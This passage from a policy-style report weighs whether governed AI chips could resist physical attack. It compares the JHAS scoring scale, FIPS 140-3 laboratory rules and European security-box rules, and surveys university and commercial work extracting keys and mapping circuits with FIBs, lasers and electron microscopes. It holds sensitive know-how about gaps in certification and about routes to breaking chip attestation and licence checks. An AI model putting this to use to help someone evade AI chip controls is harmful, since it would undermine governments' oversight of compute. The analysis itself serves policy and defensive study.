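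For an AI chip, this would give a higher score to a design in which every processor has its own attestation or licensing key. But the score counts only the effort of repeating an attack on one more device, whether the attacker wants to break two devices or 100,000. Unless it finds a class break, a company that needs to unlock every chip in a data centre faces a much larger task than a score of 34 points reflects.

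### No separate level for states

The scale has no separate level for states because its highest level covers every score of 31 or more. An attack that used public information but otherwise needed the most time, expertise, samples and equipment the table allows would score 23 in identification and 30 in exploitation, ignoring any extra points for a difficult package. The chip would get the same rating for that total of 53 as for a total of 31.

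The top band for each factor is just as broad. "Over four months" could mean five months or two years. "Multiple experts" could mean two people or an institute with hundreds of staff, and a €250,000 machine is in the same price band as one that costs several million. The general Common Criteria method does not solve this problem, because its longest time band starts at six months.

Merle's slides show that 31 points was already the threshold for the top rating in the early versions of the table. Version 2.0 added extra points for multiple experts and multiple bespoke machines, but Merle reported that the boundaries between resistance levels had not changed. Evaluators can give a more demanding attack more points, but they have no higher resistance level to award.

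This makes sense for bank cards, because their makers mainly need to know whether an attack would be worthwhile for criminals, who will usually look for an easier target if the cost is too high. A government trying to escape controls on AI chips might be willing to spend far more than anyone could steal from a bank card.

Such a government could carry out the 34-point attack, which needs specialists in two fields, fewer than 30 chips, access to a high-end FIB and perhaps a few months of work. A wealthy company could probably afford it too. Either might therefore break a chip that had this weakness but still passed at AVA_VAN.5.

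### GlobalPlatform's criticism

The JHAS method is now often used for products other than smartcards because few accepted alternatives exist. Jeremy O'Donoghue, who chairs GlobalPlatform's group of attack experts, criticised this practice in May in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (2026), though his group uses the method itself. Larger hardware with protective enclosures has separate ENISA rating rules, to which another group, the JIL Embedded Devices Subgroup, contributed.

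O'Donoghue argued that the method reflects the weaknesses of smartcards. Many smartcards share keys, so breaking one can compromise others that use the same key. Their software is relatively simple and hard to update, which makes physical attacks especially important. A phone's processor more often has a unique identity and receives regular software fixes. Physically extracting its key compromises only that phone, unless the attacker also finds an easy way to recover keys from others. He considered remote attacks a much greater concern for connected devices.

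He also thought the method handled complex software attacks poorly. His example was an attack that combined four flaws to target the protected area of a Qualcomm phone processor. He estimated that each flaw would score only 6 to 8 points for identification, although finding all four and making them work together was much harder than finding one. Evaluators following ENISA's rules would rate the complete attack, so they could not just add the four scores. They would normally use the highest level of expertise and equipment that any step required, and the extra difficulty would mainly raise the score for time.

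Much of this criticism applies to AI processors, which also run complex software and can have unique keys. However, O'Donoghue's case for giving physical attacks less weight is weaker for these chips. A phone's owner usually wants its security to work against an attacker who is somewhere else, whereas the owner of a governed AI chip may be the attacker, with permanent possession of the hardware and a laboratory budget. A rating method for these chips would need to cover both software attacks that spread easily and physical attacks by an owner with a FIB.

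Eurosmart took a different position from O'Donoghue in a consultation response on EU legislation the same month, though it was not responding to his slides. It wanted penetration testing, in which evaluators try to break the product, to remain compulsory at the "high" assurance level. It argued that tests of security-critical products should cover advanced software, side-channel and physical attacks where relevant. GlobalPlatform's group is preparing a catalogue of hardware and software attacks and a rating system that takes better account of software.

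## What FIPS 140 test rules require by comparison

The United States and Canada have a different system for testing products that protect data with cryptography. A private laboratory tests each product against a standard called FIPS 140, and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) decides whether to issue a certificate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, both government bodies, run the CMVP jointly. US federal agencies must use cryptographic products that have passed. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) is the current version, FIPS 140-3. A "module" can be software, a single chip or a complete device.

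A FIPS laboratory checks whether a product meets a list of requirements, while a European laboratory working at AVA_VAN.5 has to look for any practical way to break the product, listed or not. A FIPS certificate is therefore weaker evidence than an AVA_VAN.5 certificate that a chip would resist an invasive attack, and FIPS accreditation is weaker evidence that a laboratory could carry one out.

### The four physical levels

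FIPS 140-3 takes its detailed requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which has four security levels, each adding to the one below. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide for companies that build products around one of AMD's programmable chips, summarises the physical requirements.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
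| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering, and material that hides the internal workings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that resists probing through its openings and responds if someone tampers with a cover or door; individually identifiable seals; protection against abnormal operating conditions, or tests under them |
| 4 | Tamper detection and response over the whole enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal operating conditions and deliberately induced faults |

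At Level 3, the tamper response should immediately erase any unprotected secrets in the module. This could be valuable on a governed AI chip, because an owner trying to extract its attestation key would have to get in without triggering the sensors.

Other requirements would do less against a well-equipped laboratory. A tamper-evident seal helps only if an inspector later looks at it, and the owner of an AI chip may never allow an inspection. The rule on hiding the internal workings applies to visible light, so it does not by itself stop attacks with infrared lasers.

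A product's overall level can also differ from its physical security level, so anyone judging a chip's resistance to physical attack needs the physical rating. The US government's identity-card system, for example, requires its cryptographic modules to have an overall rating of at least Level 2, but the module on the card must meet Level 3 for physical security.

### How testers check the requirements

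A companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, specifies how laboratories test for each requirement, according to the testing company atsec (2019). It sets out what evidence the manufacturer must supply and what the tester must do, and NIST has modified some of these instructions for FIPS 140-3. The tester reads the product's documents, inspects its source code and operates the product to check that it behaves as required. NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream*, part of a project to automate this work, excludes physical tests because of their nature.

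For the physical tests, the US accreditation handbook, *NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell and colleagues, 2022), requires tools for removing tamper-evident labels with force, heat or chemicals. The laboratory also needs tools to penetrate coatings and enclosures, test locks and tamper switches, and check whether someone could see or probe the inside. For Levels 3 and 4, it must have a variable power supply and access to a temperature chamber so that testers can push a product outside its normal operating range. Level 4 adds drilling or milling into the enclosure, testing the layer that detects tampering, and using solvents to strip coatings.

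"Probing" has a narrower meaning in FIPS 140 than in smartcard work. AMD describes the Level 3 requirement as resistance to direct probing through openings or entry points in the enclosure, whereas a smartcard evaluator may probe the wires inside the chip. A product could therefore meet the Level 3 requirement without any laboratory having tried to probe those wires.

Suppose a Level 3 chip has a hard coating and erases its keys when the voltage goes out of range, but an attacker can read the keys with a laser through the back. The chip can still get its FIPS certificate if it passes all the prescribed tests. At AVA_VAN.5, the evaluators would be expected to consider the laser attack, and the chip would fail if they made the attack work and it scored below 31 points.

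One advantage of the FIPS approach for a government that buys many kinds of product is consistency. NIST and its Canadian partner wrote the test methods so that a laboratory could repeat a test and different laboratories would get equivalent results. A laboratory that departs from the methods must inform the programme and describe the change in its report. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to shop for a lenient laboratory, but an attacker doesn't have to follow the prescribed methods.

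### Power analysis and other non-invasive attacks

FIPS 140-3 treats non-invasive security separately from physical security. According to atsec, another international standard, ISO/IEC 17825, sets the measurements for testing defences against side-channel attacks, such as power analysis, at Levels 3 and 4. However, the CMVP can replace the international requirements with its own. *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020) superseded the annex on these measurements in ISO/IEC 19790, so a laboratory in the American programme has to follow NIST's list of approved measurements.

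Laboratories also need a separate accreditation for side-channel testing. Moore and colleagues require the testers to know timing attacks, power analysis and the pass-or-fail criteria. The equipment includes an oscilloscope, probes that pick up changes in voltage or electromagnetic radiation, and a shielded enclosure with temperature control. A laboratory with only the ordinary FIPS accreditation has not shown the government that it can do side-channel testing, let alone invasive attacks.

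### What a FIPS laboratory must have

The National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which is part of NIST, accredits the laboratories. Its handbook does not list a FIB, SEM or microprobing station among the minimum equipment at any level, including Level 4.

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (May 2025) suggests mostly workshop tools, such as utility knives, a magnifying glass, a rotary tool, dentist's picks and mirrors, a hammer, chisels and a heat gun. The more technical items include a multimeter, an oscilloscope and a temperature chamber. These tools suit tests on seals, cases and coatings, but they would not let a tester reach an individual wire in a modern processor.

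The lists are minimum requirements and suggestions, so a laboratory may own much better equipment. The handbook also lets it do physical tests elsewhere, for example at a university laboratory. This gives private testers another way to use university instruments, besides the commercial rental that Anderson described. But the handbook does not require this, and laboratories may also rent or lease some of the listed equipment.

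The staff requirements emphasise knowledge of the rules. A laboratory must always have at least two testers who have passed the programme's exam, which they must retake every four years. Physical security is one of the exam's six subjects, along with others such as algorithms and key management. Passing the exam is the only condition for becoming a certified tester. The laboratory's technical staff also need a relevant degree or equivalent experience. The handbook doesn't require experience of failure analysis or of modifying chips, whereas ENISA asks for it in smartcard evaluators.

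New laboratories must also pass a practical test. The CMVP gives them a cryptographic module whose design or documents may be deliberately incomplete or break the rules, and they must find and report the problems. Once accredited, a laboratory must submit at least three reports every two years, including at least one each year. It can lose its accreditation if its reports have too many faults. These checks show that a laboratory can apply the standard reliably, but they provide little evidence that it could extract a key from a chip that meets the standard.

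The handbook allows a manufacturer to own the laboratory that tests its products if the two are organisationally independent. An independent laboratory may not have a financial interest in the result beyond its testing fees. Neither kind of laboratory may test a product that its own staff helped to design. Both must also keep a log of everyone who had access to each product and its documents. The log could help investigators trace a leak, but it would not stop an employee from using what they remember about how a chip works in another job.

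Some firms run laboratories under both FIPS and the Common Criteria. Such a firm might test the seals on an encryption device and also use a FIB on a smartcard chip. Its FIPS accreditation would cover only the seal testing, so it neither proves nor rules out invasive capability. An authorisation for smartcard hardware, a list of machines or a published attack would be much better evidence.

### European rules for devices with security boxes

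European rules for larger hardware fall between the FIPS and smartcard systems. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2020) covers products made from separate components on circuit boards, where much of the security depends on a protective enclosure. These include payment terminals, smart meters, the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours, and hardware security modules, which store and use keys for banks and other organisations. ENISA's 2023 version of the same title applies under the EUCC.

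The basic tool kit is much like the American one. A laboratory must possess a soldering iron, heat guns, knives, a hammer, saws, dental mirrors, an oscilloscope, electrical probes, and tools for chemical etching and grinding. It must also have unlimited access to the more expensive "specialised" equipment. ENISA includes microscopes in the imaging equipment but does not mention an SEM.

The evaluators' job is closer to smartcard work. They must know the standard attacks, adapt and combine them for each device and, at least in principle, come up with new ones. They need experience with power analysis and fault injection, and a detailed understanding of the sensors, shields and switches that protect an enclosure. A FIPS tester checks that a tamper switch responds as the rules require, whereas these evaluators also look for ways around it.

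Some attacks on these devices require custom equipment and specialist knowledge of chips. The laboratory can subcontract those attacks to a smartcard laboratory if the certification body consents. ENISA thus accepts that a laboratory may be competent to break into a payment terminal without being able to attack the chip inside. The same division of work could suit an AI server in a sealed enclosure. One team would try to defeat the enclosure's sensors, and a smartcard laboratory would attack the part of the processor that holds the keys.

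### What certificates could show about AI chips

A FIPS certificate for an AI processor might apply to only a small part of it. NIST lets manufacturers validate a block of a chip's circuitry, which it calls a sub-chip cryptographic subsystem. On an AI processor, that block could be the root of trust, the circuit whose keys and code the device relies on to prove its identity and integrity. The certificate would then not cover a licence check or usage counter elsewhere on the chip.

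A manufacturer can also reuse a validated block in a new chip. The laboratory must verify that the block has no security-relevant changes and run a full set of regression tests after the new chip is made. But under the May 2025 manual, the laboratory has to address the new chip's physical security only at Level 1, which requires production-grade components and a standard coating. An AI chipmaker could therefore put a well-tested root of trust into its latest processor and get a certificate without any laboratory physically attacking that processor.

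The manufacturer of the finished device may be responsible for most of the physical protection. AMD says its programmable chip has many useful security features, but companies building products with it must provide the coatings and enclosures and integrate AMD's tamper-monitoring circuit into their designs. If AI chipmakers divided responsibility in a similar way, the same processor could be well protected in one company's server and almost unprotected in another's. A buyer would need to know whether the certificate covered the processor, a circuit board or the complete server.

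Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?* says that validations under the older FIPS 140-2 have been on the programme's historical list since 21 September 2026. A chipmaker that still advertises one is relying on a superseded standard. NIST is also still revising the rules for FIPS 140-3. Its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026) lists new guidance on environmental testing, dated 20 November, and guidance from September 2025 on when manufacturers can reuse evidence from earlier physical tests.

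The programme has struggled to keep up with its workload. Lawlor (2025), in a presentation for the testing company Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in process in late September 2025 and estimated that the programme had about 15 staff. To shorten the queue, NIST has issued some interim validations, which last two years instead of the usual five. For these, the CMVP does less checking itself and relies more on the laboratory's report. An interim certificate on an AI chip would therefore depend even more on the quality of the laboratory.

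A Common Criteria certificate at AVA_VAN.5 for the processor's root of trust would be stronger evidence, because the evaluators would have considered invasive attacks on it. But if the certificate covered only a separate security chip on the same circuit board, an attacker could alter a licence check inside the processor without touching the certified chip.

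## What university experiments have achieved against secure chips

University researchers have taken keys from working security chips and mapped parts of much larger processors. But the groups in Cambridge, Bochum and Berlin did their best-known work on chips from manufacturing generations, or nodes, between about 1,000 nm and 20 nm, which are far less advanced than the 5 nm and 3 nm nodes of current AI processors.

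### Probing smartcards

From about 1994, television pirates reverse-engineered almost every type of smartcard chip that European broadcasters used. *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) explained how such attacks worked and what they cost. Oliver Kömmerling worked for a private German company, Advanced Digital Security Research, and Markus Kuhn was at Cambridge. In 1996, Anderson and Kuhn had reported vulnerabilities even in a processor that a government signals agency had described as the most secure generally available.

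Most smartcard chips in 1999 had features of 500 to 1,000 nm and only two layers of metal wiring. An invasive attack took between a few hours and several weeks. Attackers needed general knowledge of chip design, which they could learn from textbooks, but very little information about the particular chip. Image-processing software could help them map large parts of a processor within a few days.

A new probing station cost from tens of thousands of dollars to more than $100,000, and a laser cutter cost about the same. Kömmerling and Kuhn thought a patient attacker could buy the necessary tools second-hand for less than $10,000. A modern FIB cost just under half a million dollars, but more than a hundred organisations had one, and many companies rented out time for a few hundred dollars an hour. Anderson gave a figure of about $100 an hour in 2020, so access seems to have become cheaper.

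Attackers often began with an invasive study and used what they learned to develop a cheaper attack that left other cards intact. They could then repeat this attack within seconds on any card of the same type, which was one way an invasive study led to a class break.

Some defences failed because of simple design mistakes. On one card, the designers had extended the data wires a few micrometres beyond the protective mesh, where a needle could reach them. On others, damage to the mesh only set a warning flag, and the card's software had to erase the secrets. An attacker could prevent the erasure by disabling the part of the processor that ran this software.

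Kömmerling and Kuhn saw no effective short-term protection for smartcards against a carefully planned attack with a focused ion beam (FIB). A card has no battery, so an attacker can disable its defences before turning it on. They thought larger devices could still be protected, because a battery could keep the sensors running so that the keys are erased if someone breaks in.

From 2000 to 2005, Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking the IBM 4758, a battery-protected module that banks used for encryption. It was the first commercial product to reach the highest level of the original FIPS 140 standard. According to *Tamper Resistance*, they never found a way to attack its hardware, but they found sequences of ordinary commands that made its banking software leak keys and PINs.

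Not every battery-powered design has matched the module's success. In 2018 Skorobogatov exposed the live chip inside a Vasco Digipass 270, even though wires set in epoxy protected it. An AI server has room for an enclosure like IBM's, but designers would have to make it work with the processor's cooling and high-speed connections. They would also have to keep the software inside simple enough to secure.

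### Disturbing chips with light

The Cambridge flashgun experiment of 2002 showed that some attacks needed much less equipment. *Optical Fault Induction Attacks* describes how Skorobogatov and Anderson bought the flashgun second-hand for £20 and taped it to the microscope of a probing station. They aimed it at the PIC16F84, a common microcontroller with 68 bytes of working memory. They could set any chosen bit in that memory to 0 or 1 by moving the spot of light.

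The researchers had programmed the chip themselves to report its memory contents, so they were not stealing a secret from an unfamiliar product. The flashgun was cheap, but the experiment also needed a probing station, which they already owned. Still, the experiment showed that an attacker could control individual bits without touching the wiring, and it gave other researchers a reason to try the method with lasers.

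Skorobogatov and Anderson believed their technique would also work against the digital signatures of at least one smartcard then on sale. They gave no details, partly because they thought US copyright law might make it unwise to do so. They also delayed announcing the attack until they had developed a defence, a type of circuit that represents each bit on two wires and raises an alarm if the wires carry a combination that should never occur.

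By 2011, Skorobogatov had tested laser fault attacks on chips down to 90 nm. He could no longer aim at a single transistor, but the attacks still worked. On the 130 nm Actel ProASIC3, he found the sensitive places by trying points across the chip, so an attacker who can test thousands of points automatically doesn't need a complete map of the circuit.

Researchers have since used special lenses to cause errors in 28 nm chips, according to *Tamper Resistance*. Their laser spot was still about a micrometre wide, more than 30 times the node's nominal size. Anderson warned that at smaller sizes the attacker has to accept imprecise position and timing, and may need to combine the laser with another method. Changing a bit in a 28 nm chip is also not enough to get a key from it. The error has to occur at the right place and time, and the chip must then produce something useful to the attacker.

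### Reading memory with an electron microscope

Many chips keep programs and keys in flash memory, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. An ordinary photograph of the circuit shows the memory cells but not the charges. *Reverse engineering Flash EEPROM memories using Scanning Electron Microscopy* (Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods, 2016) showed that an SEM could make the charges visible from the back of the chip.

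They tried the method on three chips. The first was a 350 nm Atmel microcontroller into which they had loaded a known pattern. The zeros and ones appeared as dark and bright cells, and the microscope captured 640 bytes in 9.5 seconds. They estimated that imaging all 32 kilobytes at that speed would take about eight minutes, and calculated that this was about 250 times faster than the best published method, which moved a fine probe across the memory.

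The second chip was a 210 nm Atmel smartcard. The researchers could not load their own pattern because of the chip's security, but they could read some regions normally, so they knew how the data should look. They could again distinguish the two states, although the smaller cells tolerated less exposure to the electron beam. The third chip, a 350 nm Texas Instruments microcontroller, used a different type of memory cell. The images showed some variation in charge, but the researchers could not easily tell the zeros from the ones.

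Once the researchers had developed their method, a chip took about half a day to prepare and a couple of hours to image. Software then extracted the bits in minutes. Each stage had taken days to set up, so what the European scoring system calls identification took much longer than what it calls exploitation.

The published images show that the method could read bits from a smartcard, but Courbon and colleagues did not report extracting a key or a complete memory. Anderson later wrote in *Tamper Resistance* that researchers could read 256K of memory from a typical security chip with perhaps half a dozen wrong bits. The attacker would still have to work out how the chip had arranged or encrypted the data.

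The method has two limits against AI processors. It destroys the chip, because it removes almost all the silicon behind the memory. It also reads flash, whereas some large processors store keys in other ways, such as the fuses that hold a key in the main chip of recent iPhones. Anderson says that an analyst can read fuses by stripping and staining the chip, but that also destroys it. Both methods are therefore useful mainly against keys that many processors share.

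### Finding the right circuit in a large chip

A smartcard has about 200,000 logic gates, while the processor in a phone or similar device can have tens or hundreds of millions of small logic blocks. In *Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis* (2019), Courbon tested whether one researcher could cheaply find useful parts of such a processor. His main target was a 45 nm chip measuring 9.3 by 10.4 mm.

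Courbon prepared the chip in less than 40 minutes for a few dollars. A scanning electron microscope then took about 4,500 pictures in 8.5 hours, and software joined the pictures within minutes. Courbon photographed only the layer that contains the transistors, after removing all the wiring above it. He could recognise repeated blocks by their shape and use their positions to look for registers or circuits that accelerate encryption.

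This was far from a complete reconstruction, because without the wiring the pictures did not directly show what each block did or how it connected to the others. Courbon also did not extract a secret. His map is useful because it reduces the area an attacker has to search with a laser or another instrument, which could save samples as well as time.

His figures give a rough idea of how the work would grow on an AI processor. If the processor had eight times the area of his chip and required pixels a quarter as wide, each layer would contain 128 times as many pixels, and the same microscope would need about 45 days of continuous work to photograph one layer. Courbon noted that some microscopes use up to 91 beams at once. If the time fell in proportion, such a microscope could photograph the layer in about 12 hours.

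A state or wealthy company could therefore afford to photograph the transistor layer. Recovering the wiring is harder, because the analysts would have to delayer a wide chip evenly and match up the images. Commercial firms have more experience doing this on recent chips than most universities do.

X-rays could make it unnecessary to strip the chip. The Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, has used them to image chips in three dimensions. In 2019 Courbon rated X-ray work as more expensive than ordinary reverse engineering, and reported that researchers had examined volumes of only a few dozen cubic micrometres. That is a tiny part of a processor, but it might be enough to study a circuit that analysts had already located. The most powerful X-ray sources are large shared facilities, so a company attacking a governed chip would have to explain why it wanted to use one or hide what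 it was doing.

In *Finding the AES Bits in the Haystack*, the German team of Kison, Frinken and Paar used a scanning electron microscope to find and observe an encryption circuit in an XMEGA microprocessor. The circuit was dedicated to AES, a widely used encryption standard. Voltage differences changed the brightness of the microscope image, which let the team locate the circuit and the wires that carried its data. This gave them a starting point for reconstructing the circuit. An attacker with a governed AI chip would face the same task on a larger scale.

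### Comparing chips with their designs

The most systematic of these experiments tested inspection instead of attack. Endres Puschner and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy looked for hardware Trojans, malicious changes that a factory or supplier might add to a chip. They compared chips at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm with their design files (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, 2023).

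Because the team could not alter the finished chips, Thorben Moos, who had designed them during his doctorate, made small changes to the design files so that they no longer matched the chips. The other researchers, who did not know what he had changed or where, photographed the chips' lowest layers with an SEM and used software to look for the differences.

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of logic blocks. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million blocks. They thought a cleaner room and a microscope built for photographing chips would improve the results.

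The researchers reported the failures in this experiment as well as the successes, and released their images, design data and software so that others could check the work. The experiment is good evidence that a university team could photograph a 28 nm chip well enough to recognise almost all of its basic blocks, but weaker evidence about attacks, because the team had the complete design. Someone opening an AI processor without the design would first have to work out what each block did.

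The method might also help a government check whether someone had modified an AI chip. An inspector could take apart a small sample of suspect processors, destroying them, and compare them with the manufacturer's design. But an attacker with a FIB might change only the upper wiring, which an inspection of the lowest layers could miss. The inspector would also need the design files and the owner's chips.

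### The smallest published targets

Published work from Berlin comes closer to modern processors. Researchers there have used failure-analysis instruments in security research. In 2013, Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues published work on circuit edits through the back of a chip. In 2017, Shahin Tajik and colleagues used optical probing on a 28 nm FPGA, a chip whose circuit the buyer can reprogram. In 2018, Heiko Lohrke and colleagues extracted a key from a 20 nm FPGA.

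Of the university teams named here, Lohrke's published a key extraction from the smallest node. The result dates from 2018, so researchers may now be able to attack smaller nodes. The result also doesn't limit what non-invasive attacks can reach, because an attacker who finds a software flaw or a useful variation in power consumption may not need to resolve individual transistors.

The table shows how far the other experiments were from extracting a key from a working modern chip.

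| Work | Smallest node | Was the chip running? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kömmerling and Kuhn | About 500 nm | Yes, during probing | Protected programs and data |
| Skorobogatov and Anderson | Not stated | Yes | Control of individual memory bits |
| Skorobogatov | 130 nm | Yes | Encryption key |
| Courbon and colleagues | 210 nm | No | Images of stored bits |
| Courbon | 45 nm | No | Partial map of the circuit |
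| Ruhr University Bochum | 28 nm | No | Comparison with the design |

Moving from 20 nm to 5 nm or 3 nm would make several parts of an attack harder. A laser spot about a micrometre wide would cover many more transistors, so the signals from neighbouring circuits would be harder to separate. A FIB operator would have less room to cut one wire without damaging another. The attacker might also have to thin the back of the processor while leaving it enough cooling and mechanical support to run.

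Some of these difficulties are smaller than node names imply. Courbon pointed out that even as nodes approach 7 nm, the transistors and the blocks built from them are larger than the name suggests. He argued that an attacker could reduce a laser's energy until only the centre of the beam was strong enough to disturb a block. Laser attacks may therefore continue to work on newer chips, but he did not demonstrate one at 7 nm.

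The size of the processor may be as much of an obstacle as the size of its transistors. Anderson's example was the PlayStation 2, where Sony used a circuit hidden in a large chip to block unlicensed accessories. According to *Tamper Resistance*, rival manufacturers needed several years and millions of dollars to overcome it. Those manufacturers had a strong commercial motive, but a company that wanted to unlock thousands of AI processors could have a stronger one and might be able to spend much more.

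An AI chipmaker could also make the attacker's job easier by putting the keys in a separate security chip. Anderson reported that in 2019 most smartcard chips were made at about 90 nm and the smallest at about 65 nm, with 40 nm products announced. If a similar chip protected an AI processor's licence, the attacker could work at a node where university groups have much more experience. The 3 nm processor would make the attack harder only if it checked the security chip's responses in a way that made them hard to fake.

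### Staff, equipment and funding

The published experiments needed few researchers. Courbon wrote the 45 nm study alone, the flashgun experiment had two authors, and the comparison of chips and designs had six. These numbers leave out technicians, earlier students and the people who maintained the instruments, but they suggest that an attack team could begin with a few specialists if it had access to a good laboratory.

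Attacking a governed AI chip would need several kinds of knowledge. Anderson said his group had backgrounds in mathematics, physics, software and banking. The Bochum experiment depended on Moos, who knew the chips because he had designed them. A wealthy company could recruit people with each of these skills, but it would have to get them to work together on an unfamiliar processor.

The universities did not always have the best equipment. Skorobogatov and Anderson used a flashgun because they had a very limited budget and their laser seemed unsuitable. Two decades later, the Bochum researchers saw a specialised microscope and a clean room as possible improvements. A state or large chip company could buy both, so the university results probably understate what well-funded teams can do with the same methods.

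Public money paid for much of the work. The German Research Foundation funded the Bochum project through a research centre called CASA, and the European Research Council, the EU and the Belgian region of Wallonia also contributed. The EU also supported Skorobogatov's work on optical faults. At Cambridge, Courbon held a fellowship from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. In his talk *From an overview of hardware reverse engineering techniques to the practical evaluation* (2018), Courbon described his project as extending the ability of hardware methods to extract data.

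Governments have also taken part directly. Kison and colleagues included two researchers from the forensic institute of Germany's federal criminal police, one of whom also belonged to the university. The police later worked with the Bochum team on its comparison of chips and designs. The partnership was natural because police need to recover data from seized devices. A government can therefore acquire expertise from a university through ordinary research, without asking it to attack an AI chip.

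Private companies have similar connections. Christopher Woods, who worked on the memory-reading experiment, came from Quo Vadis Labs, the company behind the sensor that Skorobogatov promoted in 2011. Anderson said friendly manufacturers gave his group samples of their competitors' products to break. Chipmakers can thus use academic research to expose a rival's weaknesses, and the researchers get chips they might otherwise struggle to obtain.

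These connections do not show that a university would knowingly help someone evade controls on AI chips. But a customer could ask for help with a smaller task with a legitimate use, such as locating an encryption circuit or preparing a 5 nm chip for imaging. The researchers might never learn what the customer planned to do with the result.

### Successes and failures outside the literature

Researchers have less reason to publish a failed attack, because the failure may show only that they lacked time or skill. Anderson's account of the IBM 4758 is an exception, and it appeared in a textbook alongside his successful attacks on the module's software. Without knowing how many other projects failed, nobody can estimate from the published successes how likely a new team is to break a particular chip.

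Secrecy also hides some successful attacks. Skorobogatov and Anderson withheld the details of an attack on a commercial smartcard, and a laboratory working under contract may have to withhold everything. Manufacturers can keep a discovery secret for years while they use or repair the affected chips. Smartcard makers knew in the 1980s that power analysis was theoretically possible and had patented some crude defences, according to *Tamper Resistance*, but Kocher's 1998 attack still caught them unprepared.

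Some people in the chip industry also knew that flash memory might be read with a scanning electron microscope (SEM) long before outsiders had a practical account of how to do it. Steve Weingart, who designed the IBM 4758, said in 2000 that an SEM could read individual bits. By 2011, Sharp, Cypress, Virage Logic and Synopsys had all noted the threat, and a doctoral thesis had described a successful use of the method. Courbon and colleagues published a faster version in 2016 and described it as opening the technique to the academic community.

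The same delay could affect attacks on AI processors. A chipmaker's failure-analysis team already has the design, spare samples and instruments suited to the latest node, but little reason to publish a weakness in its own product. A state laboratory would have even less reason to publish. The lack of a published invasive key extraction at 5 nm or 3 nm is therefore weak evidence that nobody has managed one, though an outside team would have no public example to copy.

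## What commercial teardowns of leading-edge chips show

Commercial teardown firms open chips several generations newer than the ones in the university experiments, including Nvidia's AI processors. Their customers buy information about how a chip is built and rarely need the chip to work afterwards. The firms' reports are good evidence that an attacker could study a governed AI chip, but much weaker evidence that anyone could extract a key from it.

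### The firms and their customers

The best-known firm, TechInsights, began in Ottawa in 1989, when a memory-chip designer spun out a small reverse-engineering group, according to its company history. It merged with its main competitor, Chipworks, in June 2016, and the combined firm had revenue of $45 million that year, according to Sharecast's *Oakley Capital completes acquisition of TechInsights majority stake*. The private equity firm Oakley Capital invested in 2017. One Oakley fund later agreed to sell its stake to another Oakley fund and CVC Growth, and CVC (2021) put the seller's return at about 18.8 times its investment. That return suggests that demand had grown considerably.

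TechInsights has its laboratory in Ottawa and its US headquarters in the Denver area. Built In SF's *TechInsights*, an undated profile on a jobs site, lists 426 employees, but this is weak evidence. According to the company's job advertisement *Semiconductor Process Analyst*, more than 650 companies and 150,000 people use its collection of reports.

Chipmakers buy the reports to compare their products with their rivals'. Patent owners use them as evidence that a competitor has copied an invention, which Private Equity Wire described as one of the main uses of reverse engineering. TechInsights also sells cost estimates and market analysis, which are useful to investors. Few prices are public, because TechInsights asks buyers to contact its sales staff, and its competitor SemiAnalysis does the same for custom work. One of the few public figures is Anderson's, of 30 cents a gate for work in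 China.

The research firm SemiAnalysis announced its own teardown laboratory in June 2026. The laboratory, in Hillsboro, Oregon, took 18 months to build, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (2026). SemiAnalysis claims that TechInsights is up for sale and has underinvested in equipment, but the two firms compete for customers, and Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had officially confirmed the sale.

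The construction time is more useful evidence. A company that SemiAnalysis says is six years old and has no outside investors set up a laboratory for the most advanced chips in a year and a half. A state or a large technology company could probably do the same if it recruited experienced staff, and it would then not need to tell an outside firm which chip it was studying.

### Photographs, cross-sections and circuit diagrams

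Analysts usually start a teardown by buying the product as an ordinary customer. They take it apart, then X-ray the chip's package and open it. They can then produce three kinds of result, which news reports often confuse.

A die photograph shows the whole chip from above. Analysts use it to identify processor cores, memory and other large blocks, and to measure their areas. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), the Oregon laboratory's first public report, compares the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones, with its predecessor. It reports that the newer chip's fastest core is 21 per cent smaller, excluding the core's private memory. The photograph did not show whether Huawei had changed the design of the smallest cores.

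A cross-section is a view of the chip from the side. Analysts cut a very thin slice and pass a beam of electrons through it in a transmission electron microscope (TEM), which reveals the shape and spacing of transistors and wires. They can identify the manufacturing process from these measurements. But each image covers very little of the chip. The Oregon images were about 0.3 to 4.6 micrometres wide. STEEL Team and colleagues warned that their smallest measurements came from a few cuts and were approximate.

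They also once aimed for the logic in the graphics processor and cut into a block of memory beside it. They did not recognise the arrangement of transistors in the slice, and a chemical analysis revealed the mistake. The miss gave the teardown firm useful extra data, but an attacker who missed by the same distance with a FIB might destroy the chip.

A circuit diagram shows how the gates in a block connect and therefore what the block does. Making one takes far more work than taking a die photograph or a few cross-sections, because analysts must trace every layer of wiring over the block. Firms therefore normally make diagrams only for selected blocks. TechInsights includes circuit diagrams on its platform. An attacker could use a die photograph to choose where to look and a cross-section to learn how small the wires are, but would need a circuit diagram, or a lot of trial and error, to know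 which wire to read or cut.

### The Kirin 9000S

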